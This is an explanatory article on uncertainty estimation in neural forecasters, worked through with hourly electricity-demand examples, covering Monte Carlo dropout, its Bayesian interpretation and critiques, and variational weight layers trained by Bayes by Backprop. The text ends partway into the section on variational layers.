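# Dropout and Flipout uncertainty in neural forecasters, and whether Bayesian layers also reduce overfitting

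## What a forecaster's prediction interval must cover

A neural forecaster is a neural network that predicts one or more future values of a quantity from a window of its past values. A plain forecaster returns a single number, called a point forecast, for each future hour or day. A prediction interval replaces that number with a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, such as 95%. One family of methods obtains the range by making the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, random. The forecaster runs many times with different weights, and the spread of its outputs helps set the interval's width. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off units during forecasting. Bayesian layers store a probability distribution for each weight, and a technique called Flipout makes them easier to train. Both methods are also reputed to reduce overfitting, which happens when a flexible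 model fits the noise in its training data.

### From one number to a range

Hourly electricity demand is a useful running example. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (Debnath and Mia, 2026) forecasts demand for the next 24, 48 or 168 hours from the previous 168 hours of demand, weather and calendar data. Let $x$ be this input window, $y$ the demand at one future hour, $w$ the network's weights and $f_w(x)$ its forecast of $y$. Training adjusts $w$ to minimize the average squared difference between $f_w(x)$ and $y$ over past windows. The trained network therefore estimates the average demand after a window like $x$, but not how far actual demand may stray from that average.

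Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Point Forecasts* that grid operators have to account for uncertainty when they balance supply and demand, just as health authorities do when they plan hospital capacity. Suppose the forecast for 7 pm tomorrow is 60 GW. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 GW, about 1.6 GW of reserve covers demand on 95% of such evenings. With the same point forecast but a standard deviation of 2.5 GW, the operator needs about 4.1 GW.

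The 1 GW figure is realistic for France. In *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, de Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026) forecast French national demand a day ahead with a statistical model (not a neural network). Their typical error, averaged over easy and hard days, was 1,000 to 1,250 MW, depending on the year and the weather provider. When they let the error variance change with temperature, cloud cover and the calendar, their score for the whole forecast distribution improved by only 1.2%, but their loss at the extreme 1% and 99% levels fell by 14% and 11%. Operators hold reserves for these extremes, which is where an interval of constant width is weakest.

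An interval's coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside it, and a calibrated 95% interval has coverage close to 95%.

### Noise in the data and doubt about the model

Electricity demand at 7 pm can differ from the forecast for two reasons. People switch on ovens, factories change shifts, and meters misread, so demand varies between evenings with identical inputs. This variation, which would remain even if we knew the right model, is called aleatoric uncertainty. The forecaster may also have learned the wrong average for such evenings because its training record is limited. This is epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about which model is right.

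A small calculation shows how differently the two respond to data. Take January evenings that share the same inputs, and let demand scatter around its true average with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 1.2$ GW. With $n$ such evenings on record, the best estimate of the average is their mean, whose own error has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The next evening therefore misses the estimate with variance

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

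The first term is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. The standard deviation of the forecast error is 1.34 GW with four evenings of data and 1.21 GW with a hundred. More evenings cannot reduce it below 1.2 GW.

A prediction interval has to allow for both the epistemic and the aleatoric term. With a hundred evenings on record, a nominal 95% interval built from the epistemic term alone extends 0.24 GW either side of the forecast and contains about 15% of outcomes. Leaving out the epistemic term instead does little harm when there are many records, but with only one evening on record it lowers coverage from 95% to about 83%.

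Even a long archive contains few examples of rare conditions, so $n$ stays small for them. RTE's *Perspectives pour le système électrique pour l'hiver 2025-2026* (2025), the French grid operator's winter outlook, puts the chance of a peak above 100 GW, a level France exceeded in 2012, at one in fifty. Two networks trained on mostly mild winters may agree to within a few hundred megawatts on an ordinary evening but differ by several gigawatts in a deep freeze. Older records also become somewhat less representative of current demand. RTE puts French consumption about 6% below its 2014–2019 average.

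Chen and Yu (2026), in *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting*, generalize the $\sigma^2/n$ result by proving that further evidence about the model lowers epistemic uncertainty on average over all the evidence that might turn up. A particular batch of records, such as a cold week that contradicts the earlier ones, can still raise it. The network must also be able to represent the true relation. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, regard this as a safe assumption for large neural networks, which can represent almost anything, but add that the same flexibility leaves them very uncertain when data are sparse.

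### What a new input changes

Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a fixed set of inputs. Give the forecaster tomorrow's temperature, call it $z$, and part of what looked like noise becomes predictable. Chen and Yu state the size of the change. For squared error, the average aleatoric variance falls by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, z] \mid x)\big] \ge 0,$$

which is the variance in expected demand that temperature accounts for once the past week is known.

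France is an extreme case because so many homes there heat with electricity. The business school emlyon cites an RTE estimate that each 1 °C drop in winter adds around 2.4 GW to national demand. If last week's demand leaves tomorrow's temperature uncertain with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, temperature alone contributes a standard deviation of 3.6 GW to the demand forecast. Combined with the 1.2 GW of other noise, this gives a forecaster without the temperature a standard deviation of 3.8 GW, compared with 1.2 GW for one that has it.

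In practice, a forecaster has only a forecast of tomorrow's temperature. Among the three weather forecasts that de Vilmarest and colleagues compared, the standard deviation of the difference between two forecasts was 0.57 to 0.74 °C, which corresponds to 1.4 to 1.8 GW at the full winter rate. So the uncertainty that counts as aleatoric depends on the information available at the time of forecasting.

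The gain from weather inputs also varies widely between series. District heating demand depends almost entirely on temperature, and in *A Deep Learning Framework for Heat Demand Forecasting* (2026), adding any of the temperature-related inputs tested gave better forecasts than using past consumption alone. Even the weakest input improved accuracy by roughly 7% to 15%, depending on the district. Electricity demand can be less responsive. In *EnergyBench*, Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir (2026) ran pretrained forecasting models live on European power markets in October 2026, with and without weather inputs. Weather inputs cut the error by roughly two thirds for wind power. For demand, the effect ranged from 13% better to 4% worse among models built to accept such inputs. The researchers attribute the demand result to the 28 days of history each model received, which already contain the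 daily and weekly cycles that dominate demand. These results cover only one mild autumn month, so they are weak evidence about January.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that adding a feature lowers aleatoric uncertainty but also raises epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. In *EnergyBench*, for example, one model, TimesFM 2.5, received the weather through a small regression fitted on only 28 days, and its error on demand rose by 31%. Genov and colleagues attribute the increase to the regression, which extrapolates poorly from so short a record.

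A network's estimates of these quantities can behave differently from the true values. In theory, the true aleatoric uncertainty does not depend on how many records the networks train on. But when Chen and Yu kept the inputs fixed and raised the share of training records from 10% to 100%, the aleatoric uncertainty estimated by a group of separately trained networks more than doubled. Researchers disagree about how far to trust such estimates.

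### Averaging over plausible weights

To turn epistemic uncertainty into gigawatts, one needs a way to say which models are plausible. Bayesian statistics does this with probabilities over the weights. The prior, $p(w)$, expresses how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data; a common choice favours weights near zero. The likelihood, $p(D \mid w)$, is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the recorded demand $D$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the plausibility of each setting after the data:

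$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

The forecast then averages over all settings of the weights, each counted according to its posterior probability. The result is the predictive distribution:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw.$$

Suppose only three settings of the network's weights are plausible, with posterior probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and they forecast 59.0, 60.2 and 61.4 GW for tomorrow at 7 pm. Their probability-weighted average is 60.3 GW. The three forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.84 GW around that average, which is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Each setting also has its own noise around its forecast, which is the aleatoric part.

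Averaging the individual forecasts hides how much of the uncertainty comes from chance and how much from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a coin. Someone certain that the coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half, and so does someone who has no idea how it is weighted. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty therefore requires keeping the individual forecasts.

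For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior has an exact formula. For a neural network it does not, because the output depends on the weights through layers of nonlinear functions, so the integral $p(D)$ has no closed form. Summing over a grid of parameter values is also infeasible. A very small demand network with 168 inputs, 64 hidden units and 24 outputs has 12,376 parameters, and trying just ten values for each would take $10^{12376}$ evaluations.

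What remains is sampling. Given $M$ weight draws $w_1, \dots, w_M$ from the posterior, the plain average

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m)$$

approximates the integral. Every draw counts equally, since the more plausible weights already turn up more often. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, notes the bargain involved: more draws give a better approximation and cost more computation. Drawing from the true posterior of a large network is itself very expensive, so practical methods replace it with a simpler distribution $q(w)$ that is easy to draw from. Monte Carlo dropout and variational layers are two choices of $q$, and the quality of the interval depends on how well $q$ stands in for the posterior.

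### Overfitting, bias and variance

Training lowers a network's error on past records, but the operator cares about its error on future days. Overfitting is the error on test data, which the network never trained on, minus the error on the training data. For a demand forecaster, the test data should come from later dates than the training data, as they will when the forecaster is in use. A network with 12,376 parameters and a single year of records can fit the effect of one strike or one televised football final almost perfectly, which lowers its training error but makes its forecasts for the next year worse.

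Textbooks explain the damage by imagining many training sets, each from the same process. Let $g(x)$ be the true average demand for inputs $x$, $\sigma^2(x)$ the noise variance, and $f_D(x)$ the forecast of the network trained on set $D$. Then the expected squared error on a new outcome is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - f_D(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(g(x) - \mathbb{E}_D[f_D(x)]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_D\big(f_D(x)\big).$$

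The middle term is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging over training sets. The last term is the variance, which measures how much the forecast changes from one training set to another. The cross terms vanish because the noise in a new outcome is independent of the training records. Regularisation is anything in training that limits fitting to noise, usually by adding some bias to reduce variance.

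Whether a regulariser helps depends on how noisy the unregularised fit is. Suppose a working day between a public holiday and a weekend truly lowers demand by 1 GW, the noise is 1.2 GW as before, and the record holds two such days. The plain average of the two has an expected squared error of 0.72 GW². Multiplying that average by 0.6 biases the estimate, because its expected value is now 0.6 GW, but lowers the expected squared error to 0.42 GW², of which 0.16 is squared bias and 0.26 is variance. With fifty such days on record, the plain average has an expected squared error of 0.03 GW², and multiplying it by 0.6 raises the error to 0.17 GW².

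Variance in this sense is closely related to epistemic uncertainty, but it concerns the networks that other training sets would have produced, whereas epistemic uncertainty concerns the models that remain plausible given the one training set at hand. Neither includes the bias. In synthetic experiments with a known truth, Chen and Yu found that sampled models could agree closely on a mean forecast that was wrong. Close agreement alone is therefore not evidence of a good fit, which is the main problem with the idea that reducing epistemic uncertainty also reduces overfitting.

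### The order of work

A neural forecaster can use random weights to build a prediction interval, either by keeping dropout on at prediction time or by training variational layers with Flipout. Repeated passes through the network give a set of forecasts, and a variance formula combines their disagreement with the estimated noise into one interval. The epistemic part of the interval should shrink with more training records, and the aleatoric part should follow the noise. These two parts need to be tested separately from calibration, which is tested on later data, because an interval can have the right coverage while its two parts are wrong. The forecast's accuracy should also be compared with that of the same network with ordinary layers, trained on the same records. If the random layers make the forecast worse, a calibrated interval around it will be wider, and the operator will have to hold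 more reserve.

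## Dropout kept on at prediction time

Geoffrey Hinton's research group introduced dropout in 2012 to limit overfitting. It sets a random share of the network's units to zero at every training step, so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. Normally this stops when training ends, but Monte Carlo dropout continues it during forecasting and uses the variation between repeated forecasts of the same hour to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The method needs almost no new code and remains in use. Besher and colleagues list a 2026 transport forecaster among their examples.

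### Masks and passes

The small demand network from the previous section has 168 inputs, 64 hidden units and 24 outputs. In this example, dropout keeps each hidden unit with probability $p = 0.9$. For each training window, the computer draws a new mask, a list with one entry per hidden unit that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It multiplies the units' values by the mask and divides the results by $p$, so that the next layer receives the same total on average. It then computes the forecast, the error and the weight corrections using the network without the dropped units, so a dropped unit's weights receive no correction from that window.

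Forecasting with Monte Carlo dropout takes four steps:

1. Copy the input window $T$ times.
2. Draw a separate mask for each copy.
3. Run the copies through the network, which gives $T$ forecasts.
4. Average the forecasts to get the point forecast, and take their standard deviation as the epistemic spread.

Five passes for 7 pm tomorrow might give 59.4, 60.1, 60.8, 59.9 and 60.3 GW. The point forecast is then 60.1 GW and the epistemic spread is 0.51 GW. This spread doesn't include the noise in demand itself, because each pass forecasts an average.

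The passes can run in parallel, so extra ones need not slow the forecast. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) used 1,000 passes to draw the plots in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, the standard error of the estimated standard deviation is about 24% with ten passes, 7% with a hundred and 2% with a thousand. Ten passes are enough to see which hours are uncertain, but too few to set a reserve.

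Averaging the passes gives the same forecast as running the full network once with dropout off if the network is linear, but the two can differ if it has nonlinear units. Seoh (2019), in *Qualitative Analysis of Monte Carlo Dropout*, trained a network with 100 hidden units on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. The two forecasts almost coincided with ReLU units, which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero, but not with tanh units, which flatten out at both ends. Seoh also found that after 40 training passes through the data, the network underfitted and its forecasts showed almost no spread, so a small spread can mean that training stopped too early.

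Practitioners differ on where to put the dropout layers. Gal and Ghahramani's theory calls for dropout before every layer of weights, including the first, where it deletes random inputs. At a 10% drop rate, a demand forecaster would lose yesterday's 7 pm reading in a tenth of the passes. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) let training choose each layer's drop rate, and the rate for the input layer fell to essentially zero on all of its standard regression datasets, which is a reason not to drop inputs.

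There is no standard drop rate for the other layers either. Gal and Ghahramani used 0.5% and 5% for networks with 50 hidden units. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) used a grid search and found that a larger image-style network was most accurate with drop rates between 8% and 18%.

### Why dropout training resembles Bayesian inference

A mask is a way of drawing weights. Let $M_i$ be the weight matrix of layer $i$ when all its units are present, and $z_i$ the mask on the units that feed it. The thinned network then has the weights

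$$W_i = M_i\,\mathrm{diag}(z_i),$$

which is $M_i$ with the columns of the dropped units set to zero. Dropout therefore defines a distribution $q(w)$ over complete networks. With dropout on its 64 hidden units, the demand network has $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, possible settings. Training adjusts $M_i$ but not $p$, which the user chooses in advance.

Gal and Ghahramani showed that ordinary dropout training also moves $q(w)$ towards the posterior $p(w \mid D)$. They measure the distance between the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising

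$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N} \int q(w)\,\log p(y_n \mid x_n, w)\,dw \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of training windows. This is the negative of the evidence lower bound (ELBO), the objective of variational training. The sum measures how badly the sampled networks fit the data, and the KL term penalises a $q$ that moves far from the prior.

The integral covers every possible mask, and there are far too many to compute. Dropout training already draws one random mask per training window, which gives an estimate that is right on average. Suppose also that demand is normally distributed around the forecast with the same variance, $1/\tau$, at every hour, where $\tau$ is the noise precision. The log-probability of an outcome $y_n$ is then $-\tfrac{\tau}{2}(y_n - \hat y_n)^2$ plus a constant, where $\hat y_n$ is the forecast under that window's mask, so the first term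 becomes a squared error.

The exact KL term is infinite because dropout puts all its probability on separate points, while the prior is smooth, with an independent normal distribution for each weight that has mean zero and variance $1/l^2$. In the appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani therefore replace each point with an extremely narrow normal distribution. For layers with many units, the divergence is then approximately $\tfrac{p_i l^2}{2}\lVert M_i\rVert^2$ plus terms that do not depend on $M_i$. Since $\lVert M_i\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, this is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. The keep probability $p_i$ appears because a column counts towards the penalty only when its unit is present.

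Dividing everything by $\tau N$ leaves the minimum where it was and gives

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(y_n-\hat y_n)^2 \;+\; \sum_i \frac{p_i\,l^2}{2\tau N}\,\lVert M_i\rVert^2 .$$

Training a forecaster with squared error, dropout and weight decay already minimises this loss. Gal and Ghahramani also show that the loss corresponds to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities directly to functions.

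### The noise-precision formula

In ordinary training the user chooses the weight-decay coefficient $\lambda$. Setting it equal to the coefficient in the loss above gives the noise precision:

$$\tau = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\lambda}.$$

Here $p$ is the keep probability, $N$ is the number of training windows, and $l$ is the prior length-scale. A large $l$ means the prior favors small weights and a slowly varying function. The formula assumes that the loss contains half the mean squared error and that $\lambda$ multiplies the full matrices $M_i$. With the plain mean squared error, the 2 disappears. Software that divides surviving values by $p$ stores $pM_i$ instead of $M_i$. If $\lambda$ multiplies these stored weights, $p$ moves from the numerator to the denominator.

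The formula does not determine the noise level by itself, because the result depends on the choice of $l$. For a year of hourly windows ($N = 8{,}760$) with $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ and $l = 1$, it gives $\tau = 0.51$, a noise standard deviation of 1.4 GW. With $l = 0.1$, the same trained network has a noise standard deviation of 14 GW. Both choices give the same training loss, because the loss contains only the ratio $l^2/\tau$.

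In their benchmarks, Gal and Ghahramani therefore used the formula backwards to calculate the weight decay from $\tau$. They fixed $l$ at 0.01 for most datasets and searched for the $\tau$ that gave the best log-likelihood on held-out data. The resulting noise level is the same at 3 am and 7 pm, which is unrealistic for electricity demand.

The benchmarks covered ten regression datasets with between 308 and 515,345 records. Dropout had a better test log-likelihood than two other Bayesian approximations on all ten, and an equal or lower error on nine. On a dataset of Boston house prices, its error was 2.97, against 3.07 for the same network trained without dropout. These are good results for a method that needs so little computation, but they are weak evidence about epistemic uncertainty in particular. Log-likelihood scores the whole predictive distribution, and a well-chosen $\tau$ can raise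 it even if the spread between passes carries little information.

### One mask for the whole sequence

Many forecasters process the past week one hour at a time. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state $h_t$, a vector that summarises the hours so far, and updates it with each new input $x_t$:

$$h_t = \phi(x_t W + h_{t-1} U + b),$$

where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function. The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vector $b$ are the same at all 168 hours. One weight draw is one setting of these matrices, so it has to hold for the whole week. Since a mask is how dropout draws weights, the network must use the same mask at every time step and change it only for the next sequence or the next pass. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, derived this rule and applied it to the inputs, the outputs and the recurrent connections $U$.

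Earlier practice was to draw a new mask at each time step and leave the recurrent connections alone, because dropout there damaged the results. With a drop rate of 0.1 and a new mask every hour, the probability that a unit is never dropped during a week is $0.9^{168}$, or about two in a hundred million, so almost nothing that a simple recurrent network stored on Monday would remain intact by Sunday. With one mask for the week, a tenth of the units are dropped throughout and the others keep their memory.

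Drawing a new mask for each hour would also distort the interval. Each pass would use 168 different networks in turn, and the noise from different hours would partly cancel, so the spread between passes would no longer measure disagreement between models.

The rule also covers long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which control their memory through gates. The gates can share one mask or have one each. Gal and Ghahramani found that a shared mask ran faster with slightly worse results. They tested the method on language tasks, and other researchers have disputed how well it regularises. According to *Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss* (2016), a scheme designed to protect the LSTM's memory cell did better in almost all comparisons. For prediction intervals, though, the shared mask has an advantage because each pass corresponds to one weight draw.

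Sapkota, Li and Li (2026), in *Variational LSTM with Augmented Inputs*, use an LSTM to predict how structures move during earthquakes and windstorms. Risk assessments need a very large number of such simulations, and conventional simulations of large structures are slow, so the LSTM replaces the simulator. Its inputs are the ground motion or wind record and the structure's uncertain properties, such as those of its materials. Varying these inputs produces the aleatoric spread, while repeated dropout passes produce the epistemic spread. The researchers report that the dropout bounds reflect how accurate the predictions are in different scenarios, with almost no extra training computation.

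### A network with one weight

The derivation shows that dropout training approximately minimises a Bayesian objective, but not that the resulting spread is the right size. We can check the size by hand for a network with a single weight.

Suppose every input equals 1 and the outcomes average 10, with a noise standard deviation of 5. The network multiplies the input by a weight $w$. Dropout removes the input on 10% of passes and divides it by 0.9 on the others, so the forecast is either 0 or $w/0.9$. With no weight decay, the expected squared error is

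$$25 + (10 - w)^2 + w^2\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

The 25 is the noise variance, the middle term is the squared error of the average forecast, and the last term is the variance that dropout adds. The minimum is at $w = 10p = 9$. The network then forecasts 10 when the input is present and 0 when it is missing, so its forecasts average 9 with a standard deviation of 3.

The calculation does not depend on the number of cases, so the dropout spread is 3 after 100 cases and still 3 after 10,000. With a flat prior, which treats all weights as equally plausible, the Bayesian epistemic uncertainty is $5/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.5 at 100 cases and 0.05 at 10,000. The dropout spread is therefore six times too large at 100 cases and sixty times too large at 10,000.

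Ian Osband objected in 2016 that, with a fixed drop rate, the dropout distribution does not narrow as the model sees more data, so its spread does not measure what the model has yet to learn.

Weight decay does not fix the method. With the penalty from the derivation, using $l = 1$ and the correct noise precision of 1/25, the forecast with the input present becomes 8 at 100 cases and 9.98 at 10,000, because the penalty weakens as the data grow. The dropout spread is 0.3 times that forecast, so it rises from 2.4 to 3.0 with more data.

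A wider network has a smaller spread, but the spread still does not depend on the data. If the forecast is split across 1,024 identical inputs, each with its own mask entry, the average forecast is almost exactly 10 and the spread falls to 0.10, whatever the number of cases. That spread is too small at 100 cases and too large at 10,000.

Checking only an interval's coverage can miss this problem. In the one-weight network, adding the noise variance of 25 to the dropout variance of 9 gives a standard deviation of 5.8. The nominal 95% interval runs from −2.4 to 20.4 and contains 97.5% of outcomes, so the forecaster looks slightly cautious even though its epistemic uncertainty is wrong.

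### Letting the drop rate follow the data

The usual reply to Osband is that the drop rate doesn't have to stay constant. In the one-weight network, a rate of about 0.25% gives the correct spread of 0.5 at 100 cases, and a rate of 0.0025% gives the correct spread of 0.05 at 10,000. The rate has to be inversely proportional to the amount of data.

Gal and colleagues accept the premise of the objection and call the fixed rate a degeneracy. A network that cannot change its dropout rate can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and it needs those weights to fit the data. Calvo-Pardo, Mancini and Olmo (2021), in *Ensemble Predictors for Deep Neural Networks*, also found that Monte Carlo dropout gave intervals with correct coverage only at particular rates. The simplest remedy is to train the network at several rates and keep the one with the best validation log-likelihood.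 But when each layer has its own rate, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of layers, and the search has to be repeated whenever the data grow.

Concrete Dropout instead learns the rate by gradient descent, along with the weights. This requires a term that the usual loss leaves out. When the drop rate $d$ can change, the KL term also contains $-K\,H(d)$, where $K$ is the number of units subject to dropout and

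$$H(d) = -d\log d - (1-d)\log(1-d)$$

is the entropy, which is largest at $d = 0.5$. The entropy pulls the rate towards one half and the fit to the data pulls it down. More data strengthen the downward pull, while more units strengthen the pull towards one half.

The other difficulty is that a mask of zeros and ones jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Gal and colleagues replace each zero-or-one decision with a smooth version:

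$$\tilde z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{d}{1-d} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $t$ is a small positive constant. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a small $t$ puts most values close to one end or the other. The network multiplies the unit by $1 - \tilde z$. Since $\tilde z$ now changes smoothly with $d$, the gradient can adjust the rate.

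Gal and colleagues tested the idea on data generated from a straight line with a noise standard deviation of 1, training networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on between 10 and 10,000 points. As the data grew, the epistemic spread fell and the estimated noise approached its true value of 1. The learned rates started near 0.5 and ended between 0.2 and 0.4, so a modest reduction was enough for these wide networks, whose weights could also adapt. This answers Osband's original objection, at least on a simple problem.

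However, learning the dropout rate does not guarantee a correct spread. In the one-weight network with a flat prior, known noise and 100 cases, the Concrete Dropout objective reduces to minimising $200d - H(d)$. The 200 is the squared error of 100 from each dropped input, summed over the cases and divided by twice the noise variance. The minimum is at about $d = e^{-200}$, which is effectively zero, so the spread is also effectively zero instead of the correct 0.5.

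This is because the mask's only alternative to a forecast of 10 is 0, which is twenty posterior standard deviations away, so the data rule it out. A wide network has many masks that give similar forecasts, so it can represent mild uncertainty, but only in the directions that deleting units happens to produce.

### A gap in the training data

Epistemic uncertainty should also grow where training data are missing. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested this in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, using synthetic curves with known true values. Each curve combined a sine wave with a random quadratic. Inputs ranged from −1.3 to 1.3, with no training points between −0.5 and 0.5. The researchers trained on 15, 50 or 150 points with a noise standard deviation of 0.05, and repeated the 50-point case with a standard deviation of 0.2.

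The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, with a drop rate of 0.15 on both. The researchers compared it with two Bayesian benchmarks. One was a Gaussian process, whose posterior can be computed exactly for a problem this small. The other was a Bayesian neural network with weights drawn by a sampling method that is much slower than dropout but approximates the posterior much more closely.

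The 95% bands from both benchmarks were narrow near the training points and wider in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, as they should be. The dropout band had nearly the same width everywhere, and in places it was narrower away from the data than near them. Training from four different random starting points changed the average forecast but not this pattern. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, the dropout network was trained on 10,000 points and the Gaussian process on 500. The dropout forecasts were badly wrong inside the hole, yet their spread there was no larger than elsewhere.

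A grid operator would be hurt most by a dropout band that doesn't widen in conditions missing from the training data, such as a deep freeze. If the band is only as wide then as on an ordinary evening, the operator can't tell from it that the forecast is a guess.

Combining dropout networks trained from different starting points improved the bands. The networks' predictions differed more where data were scarce, so the combined band widened there, as it should. Leaving dropout out of training brought the band's shape even closer to the benchmarks. Most of the useful information about uncertainty came from training several networks, which loses dropout's advantage of needing little computation.

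Gal and Ghahramani had earlier seen better behaviour from ReLU networks on a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide with about 200 points. The networks' forecasts far beyond the end of the data were wrong, but their spread grew with distance. With tanh units, the spread stayed bounded.

The two findings are compatible if the dropout spread depends mainly on how large the units' values are. ReLU values grow as the input moves away from the data, so deleting units changes the forecast more and more. In a gap in the middle of the range, the values are no larger than on either side, so they would not widen the spread. For a demand forecaster, this suggests that the spread may widen for a temperature colder than any on record but not for an unfamiliar combination of ordinary values, such as a mild public holiday in the middle of a strike.

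The 2025 experiments were limited to small networks and artificial curves, and they kept the drop rate at 0.15 regardless of the number of data points, which is the setting Osband objected to. Djupskås and colleagues did not try a learned rate, and they say further experiments are needed before rejecting the method. Even so, anyone forecasting with a fixed rate can't assume that the spread will widen in unfamiliar conditions.

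### Whether the method is Bayesian

Researchers also disagree about whether Monte Carlo dropout is Bayesian. According to *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), a network trained with dropout and weight decay performs proper variational inference with no extra computation. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021), Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues conclude that the method is essentially non-Bayesian.

Their main argument concerns the shape of $q(w)$. Dropout puts all its probability on a finite number of weight settings, which are the full set of weights chosen in training and copies of it with some entries replaced by zero. $q(w)$ therefore always has many separate peaks, even when the true posterior has one, and the data don't affect how the peaks are arranged around the full set.

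Le Folgoc and colleagues tested this on a model with ten weights and a known exact posterior. Dropout allows $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ settings of those weights, and none matched the true one, so the dropout distribution gave the true model zero probability. Its KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite, compared with 0.8 to 4.2 for the Gaussian approximations they tried.

Gal and Ghahramani's narrow bell curves avoid the infinity in theory, but they are so narrow that a computer rounds their width to zero. The zero probability matters less for forecasting than it may seem, because a forecaster needs a reasonable spread of forecasts, and a large finite set of networks could supply one without containing the true network. Deep ensembles, which are sets of separately trained networks, are also finite.

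Le Folgoc and colleagues offer a more damaging reinterpretation of dropout as a different Bayesian model, in which each weight has an on-off switch and the prior favours networks with many weights off. A full Bayesian treatment would update the probabilities of the switches after seeing the data. Monte Carlo dropout instead finds a single best value for each weight and then draws the switches from their prior, as if the data contained no information about them. This is why the one-weight network still has a 10% chance of forecasting 0 after ten thousand cases that all point to 10.

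Concrete Dropout removes part of this criticism because it fits the dropout probabilities to the data, but it still sets each dropped weight to zero. A distribution that can concentrate around a weight of 10, with a width determined by the data, needs a separate spread parameter for each weight.

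## Variational layers and Flipout

A variational layer stores a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each weight. This doubles the demand network's parameters from 12,376 to 24,752. Each time the network runs, the layer samples every weight from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Most variational layers sample each weight independently of the others, which is called the mean-field approximation.

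### Learning a mean and a spread

Training minimises the same kind of objective as in the dropout derivation, the negative ELBO:

$$\mathcal{F} = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big].$$

Dropout needed an approximation for the KL term. For a Gaussian weight whose prior is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, there is an exact formula:

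$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\frac{s}{\sigma} + \frac{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}{2s^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

The network's KL penalty is the sum of the penalties on its weights. A weight that stays at its prior ($\mu = 0$, $\sigma = s$) has zero penalty. With $s = 1$, a weight with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1 has a penalty of 1.85, and reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises the penalty to 4.15. A narrower distribution therefore lowers the training loss only if it improves the fit by more than it raises the penalty.

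The other half of the objective, the expected fit to the data, has no formula for a neural network. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp had proposed variational training in 1993, but only for very simple networks. Graves (2011), in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, estimated the expected fit by drawing weights at random, which made the method usable with almost any architecture. His gradient for the spread was approximate, because he replaced a second derivative with the square of the first. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, removed that approximation with an algorithm they called Bayes by Backprop. It depends on writing the draw as

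$$w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1), \qquad \sigma = \ln(1 + e^{\rho}).$$

All the randomness is now in $\varepsilon$, which doesn't depend on the learned parameters. A small change in $\mu$ changes $w$ by the same amount, and a small change in $\sigma$ changes $w$ by $\varepsilon$ times the change in $\sigma$, so the chain rule gives both gradients. Training adjusts $\rho$ instead of $\sigma$ because every value of $\rho$ gives a positive $\sigma$.

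Each training step then runs as follows:

1. Draw one $\varepsilon$ for every weight and compute the weights.
2. Run a mini-batch of training windows through the network and compute the loss, including a share of the KL term.
3. Find the gradient $g$ of the data loss for each weight by ordinary backpropagation.
4. Use $g$ as the data gradient for $\mu$, and $g\varepsilon/(1 + e^{-\rho})$ as the data gradient for $\rho$.
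5. Add the KL term's gradients and update $\mu$ and $\rho$.

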